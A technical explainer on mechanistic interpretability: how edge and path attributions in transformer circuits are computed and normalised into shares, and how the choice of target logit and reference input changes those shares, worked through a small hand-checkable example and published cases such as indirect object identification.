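# Normalising edge attributions in neural network circuits: methods and limits of interpretation

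## Circuits, edge scores and paths

Circuit analysis is a method for studying how a trained neural network arrives at its output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations a network's learned weights carry out. The analyst draws the computation on one input as a graph. The nodes are pieces of the network, and the edges run from earlier pieces to later ones. Each edge has a signed number that shows how much the earlier node added to or subtracted from the later node's value. A circuit is the part of the graph that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as finishing a certain kind of sentence correctly.

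A raw edge score of +5 means little until one knows what else fed the same node. Researchers therefore often normalise the scores, turning them into shares of a total, and report that a path supplies, for example, 30% of the output. When scores can be negative, these shares depend on how the total is calculated. If one path contributes +15 to an output whose value is 4, it supplies 375% of the output. If the total is instead the sum of the absolute values of all contributions, the same path may supply 54%. Both figures can be arithmetically correct, but whether either is informative about the network depends on what the scores measure and how they combine along a path.

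### How a transformer adds things up

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which does a nonlinear computation at each position separately.

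These components only ever add. At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in the much-studied model GPT-2 small has 768 entries. A component takes the stream as its input, computes an output vector and adds that vector back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built a style of analysis on this fact. At any depth the stream $x$ is the embedding $e$ plus the outputs $o_c$ of all earlier components:

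$$x = e + \sum_c o_c$$

Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, any linear operation on it splits into one term per component. A later layer begins by multiplying the stream by its input weights, so its connection to an earlier layer is the later layer's input weights times the earlier layer's output weights. Elhage and colleagues call this product a virtual weight. It links the two layers directly, even if other layers lie between them.

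Attention heads also add their outputs independently of one another, but each head contains two distinct operations. The query-key (QK) circuit compares positions and sets the attention pattern, which is how much weight each position gives to each earlier one. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from those positions. This copying is linear for a given attention pattern, so all of the head's nonlinearity comes from the pattern.

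After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the model will produce that token next. A logit is therefore itself a sum of contributions. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes the contribution of a single unit $u$ to the logit of token $t$ as

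$$\kappa_u = a_u\,(c_u \cdot d_t)$$

Here $a_u$ is the unit's activation, $c_u$ is the vector it adds to the stream when active, and $d_t$ is the direction in the final stream that raises token $t$'s logit. The length of $d_t$ already accounts for normalisation, which rescales the stream before the model uses it. The units' contributions do not quite add up to the whole logit, because the embeddings also contribute directly through the stream and Oskin leaves them out of the sum. Even at this first step, two analysts could divide the same contribution by different totals, depending on whether they include the embeddings.

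### Two names and a logit difference

Many methods in this field are tested on the same task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is Mary, the name that appears only once. The paper's measure of success was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other. Over 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A quantity like this, which the graph is meant to explain, is called the target.

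Interventions can show which heads matter. The simplest is ablation, which removes a component's output to see how the target changes. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the output to zero, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a constant. They instead substituted the component's average output over sentences built on the same template with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. Patching replaces a component's output with its value on another prompt. Path patching does this only along chosen routes, for instance from one head straight to the logits. The resulting change in the target is the effect of the component or route.

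The circuit has 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output, and patching their direct route to the logits lowered the logit difference sharply. Patching two other heads on the same route raised it, because they consistently push the output away from the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid high loss when it is wrong. The circuit also has backup heads, which do little until the name movers are ablated and then take over the copying. One of the best-known circuits in the literature therefore includes negative contributions, and ablating its name movers can have less effect than their contribution suggests.

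### Features and the local replacement model

Heads and MLPs are coarse units. The neurons inside an MLP are finer, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a separate tool to extract features, which are directions in the network's activations that ideally each stand for one recognisable thing. For example, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a GPT-2 small feature for mostly Polish surnames, whose strongest input tokens include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

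Their tool is the transcoder, a wide and sparse stand-in for an MLP. It takes the same input $x$ as the MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the input to the ReLU for that entry is the feature's pre-activation. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is feature $i$'s encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder vector, which the feature adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the squared error of the reproduction plus a penalty on the size of $z$, so that only a few features are active at a time. The transcoders can be very wide. Those trained on the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*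 (2026) have 163,840 features each. Ablating a feature there means setting its entry of $z$ to zero, computing how much the transcoder's output changes, and adding that change to the output of the real MLP.

A transcoder makes the connections between features simple. Normally, thousands of nonlinear neurons stand between a feature before an MLP and a feature after it, and the strength of the connection changes with every input. With a transcoder in the MLP's place, feature $i$ in layer $l$ puts its decoder vector into the stream, and feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$ takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector. The contribution of one to the other is

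$$z^{(l,i)} \left( f_{dec}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{enc}^{(l',i')} \right)$$

The first factor depends on the prompt, while the dot product is fixed once training ends. The derivation assumes that the later feature is active, so its ReLU can be ignored, and omits the bias because it is constant. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) makes the same argument for transcoders that keep only the $k$ largest features, since the map is linear once the set of features kept for a given input is fixed.

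Dunefsky and colleagues hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed. They treat the attention scores as constants at their values on the prompt, and normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the length of the vector before and after. Because the attention scores are fixed, the analysis can show what a head copied but not why it attended where it did.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) built on these ideas to produce the attribution graphs that much later work relies on. It used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one node can replace a chain of near-duplicates. Replacing every MLP with these features gives a replacement model. The largest one built for an 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original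 on about half of the test prompts.

That fit is too loose to explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes, which hold the part of the MLP outputs that the features did not reproduce, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. The result matches the original model's activations and logits exactly, and the only nonlinearities left are the features' activation functions. Exact agreement on one prompt does not guarantee that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

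In this model the edge from a source node $s$ to a later node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight. The virtual weight adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the stream and through the frozen attention heads, without passing through another feature. Equivalently, it is the derivative of $t$'s pre-activation with respect to $a_s$ with all the nonlinearities held constant. The pre-activation $h_t$ is then the sum of the incoming edges:

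$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

(*Circuit Tracing* prints this sum with the bare weight $w$, but the surrounding definitions require $A$.) If features have biases, each bias adds a constant term to the sum. The edge weight $A_{s\to t}$ is the signed contribution of $s$ to $t$ on one input, measured in the units of $t$.

Later work uses the same recipe, sometimes with different nodes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software that trains cross-layer transcoders and computes these graphs, with attention still frozen. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the MLP's own neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. It also makes the model locally linear, by treating each nonlinearity as a constant multiplier fixed by the input, and scores each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the target.

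### An example small enough to check by hand

Real attribution graphs can have millions of edges. The following one has seven, and its numbers are invented. Two inputs, x1 and x2, feed two ReLU features, f and g, and an output, y. There are no biases and no error nodes. Both inputs have activation 1, and the network computes

f = ReLU(6·x1 − 4·x2)

g = ReLU(x1 + 3·x2)

y = 2.5·f − 0.5·g + x2

On this input f = 2, g = 4 and y = 4.

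| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1→f | 1 | +6 | +6 |
| x2→f | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| x1→g | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| x2→g | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| f→y | 2 | +2.5 | +5 |
| g→y | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| x2→y | 1 | +1 | +1 |

Here y can be thought of as the logit difference between Mary and John, f as a feature that favours Mary, and g as something like the heads that write against the correct name. The incoming contributions sum to each node's value: 6 − 4 = 2 at f, 1 + 3 = 4 at g, and 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 at y. However, the +6 on x1→f and the +5 on f→y are in different units, so adding them would be meaningless.

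### Edge attribution patching

An edge score can also answer another question: how would the target change if this edge carried something else? The direct way to find out is to patch the edge, which costs one run of the model per edge, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small at around ten thousand. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching as a cheap estimate. It needs a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is similar but does not. If the edge carries $e_{clean}$ on one and $e_{corr}$ on the other, and $L$ is the target, the score is

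$$\Delta_e L = (e_{corr} - e_{clean})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{clean}}$$

Each edge's score is a first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line estimate from the slope at the starting point. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges. Syed and colleagues then take the absolute values of the scores, average them over many pairs of prompts, and keep the edges with the largest scores.

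The contribution $A_{s\to t}$ is measured in the units of the next node, relative to a source activation of zero. Within the local replacement model, the contributions into a node sum exactly to its pre-activation. An edge attribution patching score is measured in the units of the final target, relative to the source's activation on a corrupted prompt, and the scores need not sum to any particular value. For IOI, the required corrupted prompt can be made by changing the names, but *Beyond Patching* points out that such prompt pairs are much harder to build for behaviour that does not follow a template.

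And the guess can be badly off. In the example graph, let the corrupted prompt have x1 = 0 and leave x2 as it is. The edge x1→f then carries 0 instead of 6. The slope of y with respect to f's pre-activation is 2.5, so the estimated change in y is −6 × 2.5 = −15. Actually patching the edge gives f a pre-activation of −4, so f switches off, and y falls from 4 to −1. The true change is −5. The estimate is three times too large because f reaches zero after a third of the change and has nothing more to lose. (Integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the way, gives −5 here.)

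Syed and colleagues compared estimated patching scores with actual ones on a small trained model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak relation (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which means that the estimates were about twice the real effects. For the edges with the largest errors, they found that the target's response flattened as the change grew, as it does in the example.

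Even so, the method did better overall than an older procedure, which tests edges one at a time by patching, at recovering circuits that humans had already found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes this to the fact that picking out a circuit requires scores that rank the edges correctly, not scores of the right size. Normalised shares do depend on the size of the scores, so a set of scores can rank every edge correctly and still give the wrong percentage for each one.

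Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error. Write $\delta$ for the change in a component's activation and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the target. The error of the straight-line guess is then

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

The measured curvature came mostly from the network downstream of the patched component, rather than from the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the local curvature did worse than no correction. Computing the full second-order term takes one extra backward pass, and a version that takes several smaller steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

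Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes that the target changes smoothly along the patch. A ReLU that switches off breaks this assumption. In the example, the second derivative is zero at the starting point, so the single-step correction would leave the estimate at −15. They leave the nonlinearity of sparse features to future work. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead patches a few components for real and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. It also cautions that accurate estimates of single components' effects do not show how a circuit will respond when many of its parts change together.

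### Adding up paths

Edge scores measure what each node receives from its immediate neighbours. Finding how much of y comes from x1 requires following the paths, or chains of edges, from x1 to y. By the chain rule, a path's contribution is the activation of its first node multiplied by the virtual weight of every edge along it.

$$P = a_s \cdot w_{s\to n_1} \cdot w_{n_1\to n_2} \cdots w_{n_k\to t}$$

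| Path | Calculation | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x1→f→y | 1 × 6 × 2.5 | +15 |
| x2→f→y | 1 × (−4) × 2.5 | −10 |
| x1→g→y | 1 × 1 × (−0.5) | −0.5 |
| x2→g→y | 1 × 3 × (−0.5) | −1.5 |
| x2→y | 1 × 1 | +1 |

The five path contributions sum to 4, the value of y. The first two paths share the edge f→y, which multiplies its input by 2.5. One path contributes 6 × 2.5 = +15 and the other −4 × 2.5 = −10, which together give the edge's contribution of +5. A single path can therefore contribute more than an edge it uses, and in a signed linear graph one can add overlapping paths without correcting for shared edges. Elhage and colleagues apply the same algebra to whole networks. They write a transformer without MLPs as a product with one factor per layer and multiply it out into a sum with one term per end-to-end path. With a single layer, these are a direct path from the input token to the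 output and one path through each head.

All this depends on linearity. ReLU(6 − 4) is 2, but ReLU(6) + ReLU(−4) is 6, so f's output cannot be split among the paths unless f is frozen. A commenter on *The residual expansion*, a LessWrong post that wrote a transformer's output as a sum over paths, objected for this reason. The residual stream can always be split into the outputs of earlier components, and the paths can always be drawn as a tree, but with nonlinear MLPs the output is not the sum of those paths. The +15 in the table therefore holds for a version of the network in which f stays switched on. Apart from the sign, it matches the score for x1→f from edge attribution patching, which also assumes that f stays switched on.

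### Merging paths into one graph

Large models have too many paths to list, so Dunefsky and colleagues search for the important ones by working backwards from the target. In each round, the algorithm computes how much of the target arrives through each earlier node that feeds the end of a current path, then keeps the N highest-scoring extensions. After L rounds, it has a collection of paths of up to L edges.

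Merging the paths into a single graph requires counting each edge's score only once, even if the edge appears in several paths. In the example, two rounds with nothing dropped return seven paths. Written backwards, these are y←f, y←g, y←x2 and the four that continue from f or g to an input. The edge f→y appears in three of them, so adding its score each time would give it a total of 15 instead of 5.

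The merging algorithm avoids this by keeping a list of the prefixes it has already counted. A prefix is the beginning of a path, read backwards from the target. The algorithm goes through each path's prefixes from shortest to longest, skipping any that are already on the list. When it reaches a new prefix, it adds the prefix to the list and adds the score of the prefix's last node to the running totals for that node and for the prefix's last edge. In the example, f ends up with +5, g with −2, x1 with 15 − 0.5 = +14.5, and x2 with −10 − 1.5 + 1 = −10.5.

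The edge x1→f has a score of +15 in the merged graph, where all scores are in units of the target, and a weight of +6 in an attribution graph in the style of Ameisen and colleagues. Both conventions are sound, but percentages computed from one are not comparable with those computed from the other.

When the set of paths is complete and the transcoders make no errors, each node's score equals the sum of its incoming edges. For f, this is 15 − 10 = 5. Pruning breaks this equality. The published pseudocode ranks by signed value, so with N = 1 it would keep only y←f←x1 and show +15 flowing into a node with a score of +5. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding error nodes to account for the difference, here the missing −10.

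### Why maximum flow measures something else

An older way of following information through a graph treats the edges as pipes. Each edge has a capacity, and a flow sends an amount along each edge that can't exceed that capacity. At every node except the source and the sink, the amount coming in must equal the amount going out. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) gives the formal definition. The maximum flow is the largest amount that can get from source to sink under these rules.

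Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, applied this to attention. Their nodes are the token positions at each layer, and their capacities are the attention weights, averaged over heads and mixed equally with a direct connection that represents the residual stream. They compared the result with attention rollout, which multiplies the weights along each path and sums over paths, much as with the path contributions above. In attention flow, a path can carry no more than the smallest capacity among its edges, and the amounts that overlapping paths could carry separately cannot be summed, because together they might exceed the capacity of a shared edge.

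Attention rollout and attention flow both ranked input tokens well on one small model, which Abnar and Zuidema had trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by blanking it out, then computed the rank correlation between these measurements and each method's scores. At the third of six layers, the correlation was 0.70 for flow, 0.51 for rollout and −0.11 for raw attention. At the last layer, flow and rollout both reached about 0.7. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, no method's correlation exceeded 0.15. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the maximum-flow calculation but takes its capacities from what it calls an information tensor.

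These methods don't need to handle signs because attention weights are never negative. Edge contributions can be negative, so running a maximum-flow algorithm on the example would require using their absolute values as capacities. The edges into y can then carry 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, and the inputs can supply that much, so the maximum flow is 8, although the value that arrives at y is 4. Computed separately, the maximum flow is 6 from x1 and 7 from x2. These add up to 13 because each calculation makes the full capacity of the shared edges available to one input.

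Maximum flow also depends on the units used to measure activations. If f is measured on a scale twice as fine, its activation becomes 4 instead of 2, and its outgoing weight is halved to compensate. The network computes the same function and every path contribution stays the same, but the maximum flow from x2 rises from 7 to 8. Abnar and Zuidema describe attention flow as computing "the maximum possibility of token identities to propagate", which is a fair description of a capacity. A capacity does not show how much an input changed the output, or in which direction. On either scale, x2 has a larger maximum flow than x1, although x2 on balance lowers y by 10.5 and x1 raises it by 14.5.

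## Choosing the output to explain and the reference point

To calculate a component's share, the analyst must first define the whole. In circuit analysis this means choosing a target, which is the output to explain, and a reference point, which is the level from which to measure the target. Software often makes both choices by default, but either one can change a component's share severalfold or reverse its sign, even though the network stays the same.

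The target must be a single number, but it doesn't have to be a logit. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, an analyst can explain a feature's pre-activation in the same way as an output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds the same kind of graph for the score of a linear probe, which is a direction in the residual stream that tracks a concept. The graph then shows which features make the concept detectable on a given prompt, rather than which features raise the next token's logit.

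### Raw logits have no fixed zero

A model converts its logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, so the probabilities stay the same. But the raw logit moves by $c$, which changes every attribution expressed as a share of it.

Suppose that y in the example graph is the raw logit of Mary. Its direct contributions are +5 from f, −2 from g and +1 from x2, so f's share is 5/4, or 125%. Now suppose a new component adds 6 to every logit. This raises y from 4 to 10 and cuts f's share to 50%. The new component has a share of 60%, although it does not affect which word comes next. If it instead subtracted 14 from every logit, y would be −10, f's share would be −50%, and g, which lowers Mary's logit, would have a share of +20%.

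Sign reversals like this happen in real models such as GPT-2, whose raw logits are around −100. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found this with AttnLRP, a method that passes an output score back through the layers so that the credit reaching the input tokens sums to that score. When they started from the raw logit, the credit summed to a negative number on 99.5% of examples. They also tested the rankings by blanking out input tokens, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. A ranking passes on a sentence if blanking the most relevant tokens first lowers the target's probability more. Starting from the raw logit, AttnLRP passed on only 6% of sentences, compared with 50% expected by chance, so its rankings were nearly reversed. With a centred logit, it passed on 99%.

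### Centred logits and logit differences

A centred logit is the token's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so adding a constant to every logit does not change it. To compute contributions to the centred logit, one subtracts the average unembedding vector from the target token's unembedding vector before taking dot products. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Oskin, and Chen and colleagues all do this.

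A logit difference also removes such constants, and anything else that affects both tokens' logits equally. To compare the targets on the example, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the contributions to their logits are as follows.

| Source | Mary | John | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | +5 | +1 | 0 |
| g | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| x2, direct edge | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Logit | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The average logit is 2, so Mary's centred logit is also 2, and her lead over John is 1. The shares are then:

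| Target | Value | f | g | x2, direct edge | Component adding 6 to all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of Mary | 4 | 125% | −50% | 25% | absent |
| Raw logit of Mary | 10 | 50% | −20% | 10% | 60% |
| Centred logit of Mary | 2 | 150% | −50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mary minus John | 1 | 400% | −300% | 0% | 0% |

The direct edge from x2 adds 1 to every token's logit, so it also has no effect on the prediction, even though it accounts for 25% of the raw logit. g has a much larger negative share of the logit difference between Mary and John than of the centred logit, because it lowers Mary's logit and raises John's.

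Centring also has a weakness, which is that the average gives every token equal weight, including thousands that the model would never produce. Chen and colleagues describe the centred logit as measuring how much a component raises the token's probability, but the centred logit can rise while the probability barely changes. If another component subtracted 3 from the logit of "the" alone, the centred logit of "Mary" would rise from 2 to 3, but the probability of "Mary" would rise only from 72.7% to 73.1%, because "the" was already unlikely.

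Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend trying several targets and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ. The logit difference is close to linear in the residual stream, so it can be split into contributions from components. It also lets the analyst control for things that are not of interest. In the IOI task, the difference between the Mary and John logits leaves out whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Explaining why the model produced a name would require a different target.

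The target can also compare groups of tokens. In a task where the model must name a later year, Chen and colleagues take the average unembedding vector of the valid years and subtract the average for the invalid ones.

A logit difference can increase because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this matters particularly when the model initially favours the wrong answer, as it often does on a corrupted prompt. Damage that pushes the model towards guessing evenly between the two answers will then increase the logit difference, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

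### Why probabilities are hard to divide

People often care about a token's probability, but components do not add fixed amounts to it. Adding 2 to the token's logit can raise its probability from 50% to 88% or from 99% to only 99.9%, depending on what the rest of the network contributes. Log-probability has a similar problem near the top of its range, where it flattens out while the logit can keep rising.

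The choice of output can change where a behaviour seems to happen. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL that patched MLPs in windows of five layers. A ratio measuring how strongly the effects concentrated on the subject's last token was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With a different way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The paper also argues that probability can miss components that work against the answer, because a probability already near zero has almost no room to fall.

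### Integrated gradients and completeness

Even a well-chosen target needs a reference point. The contributions in the example graph compare each source's activation with zero. An analyst can instead ask why the output differs from the network's output on another input.

Integrated gradients answers this for any differentiable target. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it by drawing a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averaging the gradient of the output $F$ along the way. Input $i$ receives

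$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and the attributions satisfy a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i IG_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof uses the chain rule, which shows that the terms inside the integrals add up to the rate at which $F$ changes along the line. Integrating that rate gives the total change in $F$. Economists had already used the same formula to divide the cost of a shared project among its participants.

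Completeness therefore means that the attributions sum to the output minus the reference output. If the reference output is zero, they are shares of the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues express attributions this way for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They report that pairs of bonded atoms account for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. If the reference score is exactly zero, the remaining 57% must come from the features of the individual atoms.

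Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total attribution within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking this total. The check is essential when attributions are reported as shares, because otherwise the percentages may not refer to the total named in the report.

The next table applies the method to the inputs of the example graph, where x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and y = 4.

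| Reference input | y at the reference | Change in y | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | 0 | +4 | +14.5 | −10.5 | 362.5% | −262.5% |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 14.5 | −10.5 | 0 | −10.5 | 0% | 100% |

Completeness holds in every row, so the analyst cannot use it to choose a reference. With a reference of zero, the attributions match the sums of path contributions from the previous section, because f and g stay active all along the line. In the other two rows, only one input differs from its reference, and that input receives all the attribution.

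In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give an even simpler example, the product of two inputs that both equal 1. Each input receives half of the output when the reference point is (0, 0), but the second input receives all of it when the reference point is (1, 0). They treat both answers as valid because each explains the change in output from a different reference point.

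Attributions also depend on the path from the reference to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the minimum of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input stays smaller along the straight path from the reference. Changing the inputs from zero to their actual values one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each input half the credit. Both methods assign the same total credit, and they call the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

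Circuit researchers have applied the method to edges, using an edge's activation on a corrupted prompt as the reference. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one edge on the IOI task and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line. They replaced the line with a path that follows the model's gradients, which improved the resulting circuits' faithfulness to the model's behaviour by up to 17.7%. But their score multiplies the whole change in activation by the average gradient along the new path, and on a curved path that product need not equal the change in the output. The new path may therefore rank edges better without providing a total by which to divide their scores.

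### What should count as absence?

Sundararajan and colleagues say a reference should give a score near zero and contain no signal. They use a black image for image classifiers and all-zero embeddings for text. The zero embedding is not a valid input to a language model, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. A black reference image gives no credit to black pixels in the input, because they equal the reference, even if the model relies on their being black.

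A reference activation of zero is easier to justify for some components than for others. For a transcoder feature, zero means that the feature is inactive. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no such special meaning for activations in general, and they prefer to take references from a second prompt. Their example is "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". If the second prompt is the Italian translation, the comparison shows where the model stores the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", the comparison shows where the model stores the landmark and recalls its city. Neither comparison reveals components that respond the same way to both prompts.

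*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers medical inputs and an ideal reference, which is identical to the patient's data except that the signs of disease are gone. The paper proves that all of the attribution then falls on the coordinates that differ between the two. This is what a doctor looking for the lesion would want, but every coordinate that stays the same receives zero attribution by construction, even if the model needs it to recognise the lesion.

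The same thing happens to g in the example graph. Against a reference of zero, the direct shares of y are 125% for f, −50% for g and 25% for x2. Against a contrasting prompt with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, f rises from 0 to 2 and g only from 3 to 4. The shares of the total change of 4.5 are 111% for f, −11% for g and 0% for the direct edge from x2. g's share is smaller in magnitude because most of its negative contribution was already present on the contrasting prompt.

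Such comparisons can reveal content that is not visible from a single prompt. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) uses the logit lens, which multiplies a model's intermediate activations by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens score highest. On "The hot dog was", the top tokens were common function words at every layer. Subtracting the activations for "The cold dog was" brought out words such as "fried" and "crispy" from layer 8 onwards. The paper connects this to an older idea in the philosophy of explanation, that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. It also stresses that each result is specific to its pair of prompts. It averages over several contrasting prompts that share the intended difference but vary in other ways, which reduces the influence of accidental differences.

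### Changing the year from 01 to 00

Small changes to a contrasting prompt can matter a lot. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small should complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who first mapped the circuit, patched in activations from sentences whose starting year ended in 01.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, revisited the task with a method that needs no patching. It traces back from the output, keeps edges with large enough contributions, and records how often each attention head appears. When they compared ordinary prompts with prompts whose year ended in 01, the heads used for the task were important in both. This makes sense, because a model given 1701 must still avoid 1700. When the contrasting year ended in 00, almost any later year was acceptable, and the greater-than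 heads became less important. The comparison therefore singled out those heads when the contrasting year ended in 00, but not when it ended in 01.

Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching is fragile, since a person has to choose the template. Their criticism of templates is fair, but their experiment compared how often heads appeared in their own graphs and did not repeat the patching with both years. A head can be equally active on two prompts and carry different information on each. Patching in its output from a sentence ending in 01 passes later layers the information that the limit is 01, which can worsen the answer even when the head is equally active on both prompts. The original choice of 01 was therefore reasonable for an intervention but poor for comparing how much each head contributes.

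### High credit in layer 0

Chen and colleagues found a similar difference between contribution and relevance to a task. Their method, UNPACK, passes credit backwards from a target to the components that produced it, and uses a rule to stop contributions that cancel each other out from inflating the scores. They applied it to the IOI task in GPT-2 small and to control prompts with three different names. They traced back from heads in the known circuit and measured coverage, the percentage of traces in which a given component appeared as a contributor.

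When the repeated name was removed, the components that Wang and colleagues had identified by patching lost 30 to 70 points of coverage at layers 2 to 6 and about 15 points at layers 7 and 8. The ten strongest other components lost at most 19 points. At layer 0, coverage barely changed for either group. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 components act like a bias term, which contributes the same thing whatever the prompt.

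Comparing with control prompts can change how a large share of the credit is interpreted. In traces starting from the name movers, the five strongest layer-0 heads held about 55% of the credit on IOI prompts and 61% on the controls. A layer-8 head that helps steer the name movers away from the repeated name held 1.5% on IOI prompts and 0.6% on the controls. A reader who saw only the IOI shares would conclude that the layer-0 heads contributed most to choosing the name.

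This evidence is also not a good reason to dismiss layer 0, because two of its heads belong to the published IOI circuit, where they detect repeated tokens. They write at every position and so appear in nearly every trace. As with the greater-than heads, stable credit does not show that they send the same information on both kinds of prompt.

The comparison also needs a suitable control, and Chen and colleagues say that the greater-than task has none. For that task, they ranked components with and without layer 0. With layer 0 included, three of the four groups named by the earlier study ranked around ninth or tenth. When they left it out, the best-placed member of each group was among the top four contributors.

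### Everything that contributed, or only the difference

The main argument for explaining everything is that it works on any prompt. Ferrando and Voita could study ordinary text in Llama 2 without writing a second version of each sentence, and they found heads with general jobs, such as attending to the previous token. On IOI, a comparison with three-name prompts removed generic heads from the results, even though those heads were still part of how the model produced its answer. General components can also be essential. When Chen and colleagues cut the embeddings' direct input to later MLPs in the Pythia models, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 1,000.

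The argument for explaining only the difference is that most questions about a circuit are comparative. Someone who asks how GPT-2 chooses Mary over John learns little from the fact that layer 0 processed the words. A logit difference and a contrasting prompt are the better choice for such questions, if the analyst names both and tries more than one prompt. But an account of how the model produced a particular output would be misleading if it left out the shared computation.

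Comparisons make normalisation harder because the total that contributions are divided by is often smaller. In the example, Mary's raw logit was 4 but exceeded John's by only 1, so f's share rose from 125% to 400% even though its contribution fell from 5 to 4.

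## Dividing by the net total

The most direct way to turn contributions into shares is to divide each one by the sum of them all, with the signs kept. If the contributions to a node are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the signed share of contribution $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

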